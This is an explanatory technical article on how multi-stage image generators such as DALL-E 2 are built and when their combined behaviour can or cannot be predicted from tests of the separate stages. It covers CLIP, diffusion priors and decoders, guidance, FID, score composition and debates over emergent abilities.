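# Emergent behaviour in image generators built from several machine learning models

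## How DALL-E 2 is put together, and what "emergent" means

A text-to-image generator is a program that takes a written description (the caption, or prompt) and returns a picture to match it. Many of these generators are pipelines, which are chains of machine learning models where the output of one model is the input of the next. Each model or filter in a pipeline is a stage, and whatever passes from one stage to the next, such as a list of numbers or a rewritten prompt, is an interface. Developers often train the stages separately, for different tasks and on different data.

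Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole pipeline that tests of each stage alone did not show or lead people to expect. It can be useful, such as a way of editing pictures that nobody trained any stage to perform, or it can be a fault, such as colours that appear on the wrong objects. In both cases, developers who rely on tests of the stages need to know how much they can predict about the finished product from those tests.

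OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and published its design stage by stage, which makes it a convenient system to learn from. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) calls the system unCLIP. The public version's models were similar in size to those in the paper, but OpenAI modified their architecture, trained them for longer, and used a larger dataset filtered for aesthetic quality and safety. The numbers below describe the paper's version, so tests of the public product concern slightly different stages.

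### CLIP: from words to numbers

DALL-E 2 first passes a caption, such as "a red cube on top of a blue cube", to CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 in DALL-E 2) that represents the text or image. Training gives matching images and captions similar embeddings, so the embedding of a photograph of two cubes is close to that of a sentence about two cubes.

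The method comes from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, who collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. They trained both encoders together by contrast. The procedure takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, embeds all of them, and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives an N × N table. Training then raises the N similarities that belong to true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. For image i the loss is

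−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, multiplied by a learned scale factor. The same calculation runs in the other direction, with captions choosing among images, and the final loss is the average of the two. With a batch of 32,768 pairs, each image poses a multiple-choice question with 32,768 possible answers.

Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. This model learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted which words occurred and ignored their order. Switching that baseline to the contrastive task made it another four times more efficient. But the contrastive loss rewards only features that help to tell the captions in a batch apart, so it doesn't reward preserving anything else about the sentence.

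For DALL-E 2, OpenAI trained a later, larger version of CLIP on about 650 million images, then froze its weights while training the prior and the decoder. CLIP's training therefore did not depend on how well its embeddings would work for generating images.

### The prior: choosing a picture to describe

One caption fits many pictures. The cubes could be wooden or glass, on a table or on grass, in a photograph or a drawing. The second stage, the prior, takes the caption and its CLIP text embedding and produces a CLIP image embedding, which represents one picture that could match the caption.

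The prior is a diffusion model, and so are all the stages after it. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, a paper on OpenAI's previous generator, set out the method. It begins with a real training example and adds a little random noise, many times over, until almost nothing but noise remains. A neural network then learns to undo the damage. It receives a noisy version xₜ and the step number t, and it has to predict the noise ε that the procedure added. The loss is the average squared error:

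E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. To make something new, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a predicted portion of it at each step. A different random start leads to a different result, which is how one caption can yield many pictures.

The DALL-E 2 prior applies this recipe to a list of 1,024 numbers instead of pixels. Ramesh and colleagues got better results when the network predicted the clean embedding z directly, so the loss is E ‖f(zₜ, t, y) − z‖², where y is the caption and z is the CLIP embedding of the real image that came with it. They trained the prior, the decoder and the upsamplers on about 250 million images, leaving out CLIP's noisier data because it had lowered image quality in early evaluations. At generation time, the prior produces two candidate embeddings, and the system keeps the one with the higher dot product with the caption's text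 embedding.

The prior passes its choice to the decoder as only 1,024 numbers, while a finished picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels has more than three million colour values. Even those 1,024 numbers are partly redundant. When Ramesh and colleagues compressed them to 319 for an alternative version of the prior, the average error in reconstructing them stayed below 1%.

### The decoder and guidance

The decoder turns the embedding into a 64 × 64 pixel image. It reuses GLIDE's architecture, with the embedding as an extra input. To train it, OpenAI computed a real image's CLIP embedding, added noise to the image, and had the network predict that noise using the embedding. The decoder also receives the caption through a text encoder kept from GLIDE. OpenAI hoped this encoder would supply what CLIP misses, such as which property belongs to which object, but found that it helped little.

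During training, the decoder received only embeddings of real images, but in use it receives only embeddings produced by the prior. If the prior's embeddings differ systematically from real ones, the decoder is handling a kind of input it wasn't trained on, and a good score on real embeddings is weaker evidence that it will work well in use.

Random noise determines the details that the embedding doesn't specify. Ramesh and colleagues encoded existing images and decoded each embedding several times. The variations of a surrealist painting kept the clock and the style, while inessential details changed. Comparing the samples shows which features the embedding passes to the decoder, because those stay constant while the others vary.

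At this stage the system also applies guidance, a sampling adjustment that pushes the output towards the prompt, usually at the cost of variety. DALL-E 2 uses the form that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the conditioning information is sometimes missing (in the DALL-E 2 decoder, the embedding 10% of the time and the caption 50%), so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. In sampling, the system compares the two predictions and exaggerates the difference:

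ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ | nothing) + s · ( ε̂(xₜ | c) − ε̂(xₜ | nothing) )

Here c is the conditioning information and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction, and larger values overshoot it. Ho and Salimans illustrated the effect with three overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. As the guidance strength rises, each class moves away from the others and most of its probability gathers in a smaller region, so the samples become more typical of their class but less varied. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) measured the same trade-off on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator, and found that measures of variety typically fell as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

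### The upsamplers

Two more diffusion models, the upsamplers, enlarge the picture, first to 256 × 256 pixels and then to 1024 × 1024, adding plausible detail. They were trained to restore real images from shrunken versions, using random crops a quarter of the full size. To make the upsamplers more robust, Ramesh and colleagues slightly damaged the small images during training, using blur for the first upsampler and a more varied set of defects for the second. This makes sense because in use the small image comes from another model and has flaws.

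The upsamplers don't receive the caption. The team tried giving it to them and found no benefit. In our cube example, the second upsampler receives only a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, so if the colours are already wrong, it doesn't have the information to correct them.

| Stage | Input in use | Output | Parameters | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Caption and its CLIP text embedding | CLIP image embedding | 1 billion | 64 per candidate |
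| Decoder | Image embedding and caption | 64 × 64 picture | 3.5 billion | 250 |
| First upsampler | 64 × 64 picture | 256 × 256 picture | 700 million | 27 |
| Second upsampler | 256 × 256 picture | 1024 × 1024 picture | 300 million | 15 |

### Why the split is legitimate

Ramesh and colleagues justified the division between prior and decoder with one line of probability theory. Let x be an image, y its caption and z the image's CLIP embedding. Then

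P(x|y) = P(x, z|y) = P(x|z, y) · P(z|y)

The left-hand side represents the pictures a user wants, in the proportions in which they would occur with this caption. The first equality holds because CLIP always computes the same z from the same x, so including z does not change the probability. The second is the chain rule of probability. Together they show that drawing a description of a picture that suits the caption, and then a picture that suits both the description and the caption, is equivalent to drawing a picture for the caption directly. The prior models the right-hand factor, and the decoder models the other.

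For the full system the product is longer:

P(x₁₀₂₄|x₂₅₆) · P(x₂₅₆|x₆₄) · P(x₆₄|z, y) · P(z|y)

The numbers give the width of the picture in pixels. The strict chain rule would keep y and z in the first two factors as well. Dropping them assumes that the small picture already contains everything the caption could contribute. This is plausible for a picture of a meadow but less so for one of a signboard, whose letters may be unreadable at 64 pixels even though the caption includes them.

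The equation describes true distributions, which the trained stages only approximate. It doesn't limit the effect of their combined errors. Guidance and the choice between two candidate embeddings are also deliberate departures from this product, made because people prefer the resulting pictures.

### FID, the usual score

Much of the evidence about image generators comes as an FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed. They ran real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and recorded the activity of one of its last layers. For each set they computed the mean m and the covariance C of those activations, meaning how the activations vary together. The score is the distance between two bell-shaped distributions with these values:

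FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½ )

A lower score is better, and two sets of images with identical statistics score zero. Heusel and colleagues checked the measure by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and other defects to real images, and the score rose steadily as the damage increased.

On MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, DALL-E 2 had an FID of 10.39 and GLIDE 12.24. Neither model was trained directly on that set. FID is calculated over a whole collection of pictures and does not use their captions, so a generator that swapped the colours of every pair of cubes could still score well if the swapped cubes looked like real ones on average. Ramesh and colleagues warned that FID does not always agree with human judgment, and they also ran human comparisons.

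### The other common design

Most text-to-image diffusion models since then have instead divided the work among a text encoder, an autoencoder and a denoiser. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, developed this scheme to save computing time, because training the strongest diffusion models on pixels took 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor. They first trained an autoencoder, in which one half shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers and the other half rebuilds the image from the grid. They then trained the denoiser to remove noise from these grids, with the same noise-prediction loss as before. The denoiser uses the caption through cross-attention, which lets each position in the grid draw on the caption's word vectors in proportion to their relevance. After the last denoising step, the second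 half of the autoencoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass, without using the caption.

Stable Diffusion and its successors use this design, which has no prior. The caption reaches the denoiser as a sequence of vectors rather than as a single image embedding, and the compressed grid preserves the layout of the picture. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser. Later systems typically use an outside encoder, such as CLIP or the language model T5, according to *Redirecting the Flow* (2026), and have replaced the convolutional denoiser of the early versions with a transformer. Using an outside encoder makes the system more of a pipeline, because the encoder's developers trained it for another purpose.

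The three-part design is still in use in 2026. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that joins a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to an autoencoder that shrinks each side of an image sixteenfold and a transformer that denoises the result. The model's successor, Qwen-Image-2.1, came out with open weights in September 2026 (gen-ai.news, 2026) and probably has the same three parts, since it is an update within the same family. *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most widely used open-weight image models are still diffusion models.

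Some new open models depart from this design. Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, whose weights NVIDIA released for research use in November 2026, has no denoiser. It predicts codes for patches of the picture one after another, much as a language model predicts words, and a separate decoder turns the codes into pixels (*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, 2026). This is still a pipeline, and NVIDIA adds further stages to it. One language model plans the picture, and another compares up to four candidates and keeps the best. Without changing the generator, these additions raised the score on GenEval2, a test of how faithfully pictures follow prompts, from 31.71 to 52.56. Other researchers remove the autoencoder and denoise pixels directly, as in *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

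### Three senses of "emergent"

People often call anything that surprises them "emergent". Ramesh and colleagues found one such surprise using a picture of a Granny Smith apple with the word "iPod" laid over it. Given three possible labels, CLIP assigned "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and the apple 0.02%. But when the researchers fed the picture's embedding to the decoder, it produced images of apples and never an iPod. The result is less strange in hindsight, because the label scores measure only the embedding's similarity to a few phrases, while the decoder can use all 1,024 numbers in the embedding, which evidently still held information about the apple. Surprise depends on what an observer knows, and it fades once someone has an explanation.

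In a second sense, which doesn't depend on an observer, a property is emergent if the whole has it and no part does. The DALL-E 2 pipeline can turn a sentence into a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels, which no single stage can do. By this standard, every working machine has emergent properties. Image editing is a more interesting example, because no stage was trained to do it. Ramesh and colleagues took a photograph of a Victorian house, computed the difference between the text embeddings of "a photo of a modern house" and "a photo of a victorian house", and rotated the photograph's embedding part of the way in that direction. The decoder then drew a modern house. But the researchers designed this procedure knowing that CLIP places texts and images in one space, so the second sense includes abilities that engineers planned.

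The philosopher Mark Bedau gave a stricter definition in his paper *Weak Emergence* (1997). A feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the system's parts, their rules and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system. A standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules about their neighbours. The rules determine what happens to every starting pattern, but for many patterns the only way to find out is to run the game. Bedau distinguished weak emergence from strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not reduce to those of its parts.

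The definition is rather too broad for image generators, because it makes a dull, expected picture of a cube as weakly emergent as a bizarre one. Once the random numbers are fixed, the caption and the weights determine every DALL-E 2 picture, but computing it takes about 420 denoising steps, and nobody knows another way to obtain the exact pixels. General patterns differ from individual pictures because they often have short explanations. For instance, a toy example with three clouds of points shows why more guidance reduces variety. Where no such explanation is known, it is rarely possible to prove that none exists.

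### A working test

A more practical test for judging evidence is whether someone who had never run the joined system could have predicted the behaviour. Suppose this person knows the design, including what passes between the stages and what each stage was trained on, and has test results for every stage on the kind of input used in its training. If they could have predicted the behaviour and roughly how often it occurs, it is not emergent in the sense used here, however impressive or annoying it may be.

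DALL-E 2 produces weak detail in crowded scenes, such as Times Square. Ramesh and colleagues attributed this to the 64 × 64 starting picture, and anyone who knew the picture's size could have predicted the problem.

When Ramesh and colleagues kept the prior's embeddings fixed and raised the guidance of DALL-E 2's decoder, lighting and shadows became more realistic while the content stayed as varied as before. The prior had already determined the content, so guiding the decoder could not make it less varied. In GLIDE, whose architecture the decoder shares, stronger guidance made pictures for the same caption converge in camera angle, colour and size, and a forecaster with those results would have expected the same of DALL-E 2. A careful reader of DALL-E 2's design might have guessed the direction of guidance's effect, though hardly its size.

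DALL-E 2 puts colours on the wrong cube more often than GLIDE does, and whether this fault counts as emergent depends on which test results a forecaster has. Radford and colleagues had tested the original CLIP on more than 30 datasets, for skills such as reading text in images and naming objects, but high scores on such tests give little warning of the fault. A forecaster with only those scores would have called it emergent. But when Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder the embeddings of existing pictures with differently coloured objects, it often mixed up the colours too, so a forecaster who had run that check would have predicted the fault.

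## What mathematics says about joined models

The product of conditional probabilities behind DALL-E 2 doesn't show how inaccurate the whole system can be when each stage is only nearly right. For stages joined in a chain, a short proof gives a reassuring limit on that inaccuracy.

### Errors in a chain add up

A common measure of the gap between a true distribution P and a model's distribution Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

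KL(P ‖ Q) = E log(P / Q)

The E stands for an average over examples from P. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a pipeline with two stages: a prior that draws an embedding z for the caption y, and a decoder that draws a picture x for z and y. P and Q both factor into the same two pieces, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

KL( P(x,z|y) ‖ Q(x,z|y) ) = KL( P(z|y) ‖ Q(z|y) ) + E KL( P(x|z,y) ‖ Q(x|z,y) )

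The terms on the right are the prior's divergence and the decoder's, with the decoder's averaged over real embeddings. But the user receives only x, so z has to go. Splitting the left-hand side in the opposite order gives

KL( P(x,z|y) ‖ Q(x,z|y) ) = KL( P(x|y) ‖ Q(x|y) ) + E KL( P(z|x,y) ‖ Q(z|x,y) )

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence of the finished pictures is at most the sum of the prior's divergence and the decoder's. Each upsampler adds one more term to this sum, and if every stage is perfect, the whole chain is too.

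The bound also limits how often a fault can occur. If real pictures for a caption never have a colour on the wrong cube, the share of the pipeline's pictures with this fault is at most 1 − e^(−KL), with KL in natural-logarithm units. For example, if four stages each have a divergence of 0.005, the total is at most 0.02, so no more than 2% of pictures can have the fault.

This partly answers the worry that DALL-E 2's decoder learned only from embeddings of real images. The decoder's term averages over real embeddings, so testing the decoder on those is valid if the prior's divergence is also small. A prior with a small divergence rarely produces embeddings that no real image would have.

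Developers seldom know these divergences. The denoising loss bounds the divergence only under a particular weighting of the noise levels, and FID doesn't bound it at all. The decoder's term compares the decoder with P(x|z,y), which the decoder can match only if it receives everything in y that still affects x once z is known.

### Two perfect stages and a wrong picture

Suppose a dataset has two equally common captions, "red cube on blue" and "blue cube on red", which always come with correct pictures. Suppose also that the encoder records which colours and objects are present but not how they go together, so both captions and all their pictures share one embedding z, which is the decoder's only input.

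The prior has one possible output and always produces it, so its divergence is zero. Half of the decoder's training pictures for z show red on blue and half show blue on red, so a perfectly trained decoder draws each arrangement half the time. Its output matches P(x|z) exactly, so any test that decodes real embeddings and compares the results with P(x|z) would find no error. But a user who asks for a red cube on a blue one gets it only half the time.

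The pipeline gives every correct picture half its true probability, so the divergence is log₂ 2, or one bit. In general, for a decoder that receives only z, the decoder's term in the bound, averaged over captions, splits in two:

E log( P(x|z,y) / Q(x|z) ) = I(x;y|z) + E log( P(x|z) / Q(x|z) )

A test of the decoder alone measures only the last term. The other term, the conditional mutual information I(x;y|z), is the information about the caption that should be in the picture but is missing from z. In the example, z leaves the two captions equally likely (one bit of uncertainty) and a correct picture shows which one was used (zero bits), so I(x;y|z) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Further training of the decoder can't reduce this term. FID wouldn't detect the problem either, since it doesn't take captions into account.

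The loss can look smaller when one caption is rare. If 90% of the pictures show red on blue, the decoder draws that arrangement 90% of the time. The average loss falls to 0.47 bits and the share of wrong pictures falls to 18%, but users who ask for blue on red get the wrong picture 90% of the time.

DALL-E 2 is less extreme, because its decoder also receives the caption and CLIP loses only part of the information about which colour belongs where. The example still shows that a developer who tests stages one by one does not check whether captions that call for different pictures get different embeddings.

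### Adding the scores of two models

Developers also combine models side by side, at every denoising step. Guidance does this with two predictions from one network, and the same method can join a model of dogs to a model of oil paintings. Developers add the models' scores. The score, ∇ log p(x), is the direction in which the log probability of a picture rises fastest. Dividing a diffusion model's noise prediction by the noise level and reversing its sign gives an estimate of the score.

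If p₁ and p₂ are two models' distributions, the score of their product p₁(x)p₂(x) is the sum of their scores, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. This product favours pictures that are likely under both models. But the sampler starts from noise, and each step requires the score of the product after noise has been added to it. Each model gives the score of its own noisy distribution, and the sum of those scores is generally not the score required.

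Adding noise and multiplying do not commute, as an example with bell curves shows. The rescaled product of two curves of variance 1 has variance ½, and adding noise of variance 1 raises it to 1½. If the noise is added first, each curve has variance 2 and their product has variance 1. According to *CMAD* (2026), the order matters because the probability of a noisy picture is an integral over all the clean pictures it could have come from, and summing the scores amounts to moving the logarithm inside that integral.

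Averaging the scores, which corresponds to a geometric mean of the distributions, has the same defect. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* that for bell curves with a common centre, the two orders agree only if all the variances are equal. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) worked out what a deterministic sampler produces from averaged scores. For two curves with variances of 0.1 and 10, the sampler produces a variance of 1, while the correct variance is about 0.2. As the two curves' variances move further apart, the ratio of the sampler's variance to the correct one grows without limit.

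Guidance is therefore a heuristic, as Razafindralambo and colleagues point out. Even with perfect networks, it only approximates the distribution that its formula seems to describe.

Averaging should be safest with models trained for the same task from different random starts. With five such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, averaging lowered the denoising loss slightly, from 0.0284 to 0.0280, but FID got worse, from 4.79 for a typical single model to 4.98. On a set of faces, averaging four models improved FID from 24.20 to 23.44, but the best single model had 21.7. So a measured improvement in the prediction at each step did not reliably improve the pictures.

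### When composition works

Combining scores still often produces good pictures, including oil paintings of a dog that appears in the training data only in photographs. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) set out to explain when and why this works. They first had to define success. The goal can't be a plain product of the models' probability distributions, because any picture with zero probability under one model also has zero probability in the product, and a model trained only on photographs of a dog rules out oil paintings.

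Their alternative is projective composition. For each model pᵢ, the user names an aspect Πᵢ of the picture, such as its style or the pixels in one corner. The combined distribution is a projective composition if each aspect Πᵢ has the same distribution in the combined pictures as in pictures from pᵢ. This definition allows pictures that no single model could generate.

To build such a combination, Bradley and colleagues start from the score of a background model p_b and add what each of the other models changes:

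s_b + Σᵢ ( sᵢ − s_b )

They proved that ordinary diffusion sampling with this sum gives a projective composition under these conditions. Each model has its own set of pixels, and the sets don't overlap. Each model draws its own pixels in its own way, independently of the rest, and draws all other pixels as the background model does. The background model draws the different sets independently of one another. Diffusion noise affects each pixel separately, so it preserves this structure, and the result is the same whether the noise is added before or after the models are combined.

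They tested the theory on synthetic scenes of simple solid objects, using models that had each learned to draw one object at one fixed place. With a background model of empty scenes, the sum produced pictures with several objects, though quality fell as the number approached nine. The theory's conditions hold only approximately because objects cast shadows and hide each other, and these violations matter more in crowded scenes. The team then replaced the background model with one that draws a single object at a random place. The combination failed completely, and asking for many objects often produced none. Because the object models were the same in both experiments, testing them alone could not have predicted which combination would fail.

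The results for colours also fit the theory. Yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. The scenes had a grey background. Yellow differs from that grey mainly in the blue channel, while blue, cyan and magenta objects have blue values close to the background's. A yellow object and an object in one of those three colours therefore change different numbers in the picture.

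Style and content share pixels, but Bradley and colleagues showed that the combined distribution is still correct if some smooth, reversible transformation of the picture separates them, even if nobody knows the transformation. This result covers only the noise-free distribution, and it guarantees that a sampler can reach that distribution only when the transformation is a rotation or reflection. More sophisticated samplers also failed on the difficult colour pairs. With SDXL, a public text-to-image model, adding the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" worked, but combining a dog and a horse gave an odd result because both prompts specify the subject.

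### Repairs, and a second source of error

The sum of noisy scores doesn't follow the noisy product, but it still describes a usable path. According to *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026), the product of the noisy distributions starts near pure noise and ends at the correct product, so a sampler that stayed on this path would end up sampling from the correct product. Ordinary denoising drifts off the path. An early fix, from 2023, adds many small random corrections at every noise level, which is slow.

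More recent repairs generate many candidate pictures in parallel. Each candidate has a weight that corrects for the drift, and the sampler occasionally copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low ones. Thornton, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, computed the weights by converting an existing diffusion model into one that also estimates how probable a picture is. Another version, Feynman–Kac correction, needs no retraining, but its inventors derived the weights separately for each type of combination. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, found a single formula for a very broad class of combinations, including mixtures and ratios. So far they have tested it on bell curves and handwritten digits.

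Yu and Gao (2025), in *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores*, check the finished picture rather than change the sampling. They add noise to the picture and compare how well the model removes it with and without each part of the prompt. If "a black car" doesn't help the model remove the noise, the picture probably doesn't contain a black car, so the method rejects the picture and generates another.

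All the weighting methods assume that the models' scores are accurate where the combined pictures lie. Soiffer and colleagues tested this assumption by separating the sampler's error in following the scores from the error in the scores themselves. Feynman–Kac correction addresses only the sampler's error. In one test, the target was a broad bell curve that extended well beyond the models' training data. With exact scores, increasing the number of candidates from one to 256 cut the distance to the target from 0.64 to 0.08. With scores learned from 10,000 examples, the same change raised the distance from 0.85 to 2.83, because the weights amplified the errors in the scores.

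The same thing happened with pictures of rooms. When the training data included many rooms with both a couch and a coffee table, plain addition often failed to draw both in one picture, and correction with 16 candidates fixed this. When such rooms were rare in the data, the couch and table never appeared together, with or without the correction, and the pictures were badly warped. Combining couches with wall paintings, which occupy different parts of the picture, worked better in both cases.

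A model's training loss is an average over its training data, so it is a poor measure of how well the model handles pictures that are rare in that data. Users often ask for unusual combinations, so good scores for the individual models do not reliably predict how well the joined models will perform.

### Sudden abilities through multiplication

Multiplying probabilities can also make an ability appear abruptly. A picture of a red cube on a blue cube requires four things: two cubes, one of them red, the other blue, and the red one on top. If a generator gets each right half the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right in about 6% of its pictures (0.5⁴). If it gets each right 90% of the time, this rises to about 66%, and at 99% it rises to about 96%.

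| Success rate of each skill | All four right, if independent | All four right, possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The last column drops the assumption that the skills fail independently. If all four skills fail on the same pictures, the whole succeeds as often as any one of them, and if they fail on different pictures, the failure rates add up. The individual success rates therefore leave a wide range of possible results for the whole when the skills are mediocre and a narrow range when they are excellent. The same figures apply to a pipeline of four stages in which every stage must succeed.

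Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed this in a single diffusion model in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Each picture showed one shape, which was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The 5,000 training pictures covered four of the eight possible combinations, namely large red circles and the three kinds that differ from them in one property. The model received three binary digits instead of a caption, so a text encoder couldn't be the cause of any failure. Simple classifiers estimated the probability that each property of a generated picture was right, and the overall score was the product of the three probabilities.

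The model first learned the four kinds of picture it had been trained on, then combinations one change away from the training data, and last the small blue triangle, which is two changes away. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the fourth pass through the data, but most pictures were still red at the tenth because red was the majority colour. Blue appeared in the nearer combinations around the twentieth pass. The small blue triangle appeared suddenly around the fortieth, some time after the model had learned its shape and size, because the colour took longer to learn.

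A toy model accounts for the general pattern. If the model learns each of n skills with probability p per step, independently, and never forgets one, then the chance that it has them all after t steps is

( 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ )ⁿ

With p = 0.1, a single skill has an even chance of being present after 7 steps. Four skills have an even chance of all being present after 18 steps, and sixteen after 30. The more skills a task needs, the later and more steeply the curve rises, but the delay grows only logarithmically with the number of skills.

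In another of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, the model's abilities to draw the right shape and the right size were not independent. When small shapes appeared in the training data only as triangles, the model drew small triangles even when instructed to draw small circles, although it could draw circles and small shapes separately. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. Multiplying the separate success rates would have greatly overestimated how often the model could combine the two. On photographs of faces, the expected order of learning held only in part, with one combination appearing earlier than expected.

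### Jumps that come from the measure

The steepness of the curve above depends on the measure used. As the success rate of each skill rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of perfect pictures jumps from 0.06 to 0.66, but the average number of mistakes per picture falls gradually, from 2 to 0.4.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) used this observation to challenge a popular claim about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer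 right with probability roughly pᴸ, which rises sharply even when p improves steadily with size.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems. Under exact matching, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models, but counting wrong digits in the same answers showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under exact matching. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The paper also produced a similar jump in image models by counting how many pictures a simple autoencoder reconstructed to within a chosen error, even though the average error fell smoothly.

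Others objected that a smooth measure can miss the ability in question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used as a smooth replacement. On questions with four options, a model that always gives the first option 100% scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores much better, although neither has learned anything about the questions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show jumps after the measure is changed.

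Stronger evidence comes from training the same model repeatedly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed in their random seeds. Their results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, even under a continuous measure (the loss on the worst digit of each answer), so all-or-nothing scoring alone can't explain the clusters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. This is compatible with the claims of Schaeffer and colleagues, who never ruled out genuine jumps.

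The two accounts overlap in the experiment with coloured shapes. Okawa and colleagues multiplied three probabilities to get their score, and when they added up the properties instead, progress on the small blue triangle looked smooth. Much of the sharpness therefore comes from the measure. But the measure doesn't explain why colour came last, which had to do with the shortage of blue in the training data. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice for a picture, because someone who asked for a small blue triangle has little use for a small red one.

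A forecaster can therefore measure each skill separately on a graded scale and multiply the results. If the product matches how often the whole picture is right, the jump was predictable and is not emergent in the working sense, however sudden it looked to users. If the success rate for the whole picture is much lower than the product, the skills interfere with one another, which tests of the separate skills could not have revealed.

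## Experiments that remove or replace a stage

To find effects that tests of single stages miss, researchers take a stage out, or put another in its place, and compare the pictures.

### DALL-E 2 without its prior

The prior looks like the easiest stage of DALL-E 2 to remove, because CLIP already places captions and images in one space and the decoder also receives the caption. Ramesh and colleagues tested a trained decoder without the prior in two ways. First, they gave it the caption and replaced the image embedding with zeros. This produced clearly the worst images, which is unsurprising because the decoder was given a caption alone in only 5% of its training. Second, they gave it the caption and used the caption's text embedding in place of the image embedding, which produced reasonable images.

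The team then measured the difference on smaller models. A small prior and decoder, trained in the usual way, had an FID of 7.99. When the researchers skipped the prior and fed text embeddings to a decoder trained on image embeddings, the FID was 16.55. A third model, a small decoder trained on text embeddings from the start, scored 9.16. (The test set was not the one on which the full-size system scored 10.39, so these figures can't be compared with that one.)

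The prior's apparent value therefore depends on whether the decoder it is compared with was trained to work without it. Adding the prior cuts the FID by more than half relative to the unadapted decoder, but by 13% relative to a decoder trained without the prior. Most of the increase in FID to 16.55 came from giving the decoder a kind of input it had not been trained on.

People preferred the full pipeline to the decoder trained on text embeddings 57.0% of the time for realism and 53.1% of the time for match to the caption, each with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The caption result is barely distinguishable from an even split. The full pipeline also has an extra network, so some of its advantage could come from size.

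### The comparison with GLIDE

GLIDE resembles DALL-E 2's decoder without the CLIP embedding, so comparing the two systems is roughly like removing CLIP and the prior from DALL-E 2 and retraining. Ramesh and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures and asked which looked more realistic and which fitted the caption better. They also showed people two grids of sixteen pictures made from the same caption and asked which was more varied. The table gives the share of comparisons that DALL-E 2 won, with margins of error of about three percentage points. It also includes an alternative prior that turned the embedding into a sequence of codes and predicted them one at a time.

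| DALL-E 2's prior | Realism | Match to caption | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 48.9% | 45.3% | 70.5% |
| Code by code | 47.1% | 41.1% | 62.6% |

With the diffusion prior, DALL-E 2 was about as realistic as GLIDE, slightly worse at matching captions, and much more varied.

GLIDE's pictures were still less varied than DALL-E 2's at a guidance scale of 2.0, where GLIDE came very close to DALL-E 2 in realism and caption match. The team tested GLIDE at several guidance scales because their original settings might have caused the difference in variety. They had tuned both systems with an automatic predictor of human realism judgments, and strong guidance tends to make pictures more realistic and more alike.

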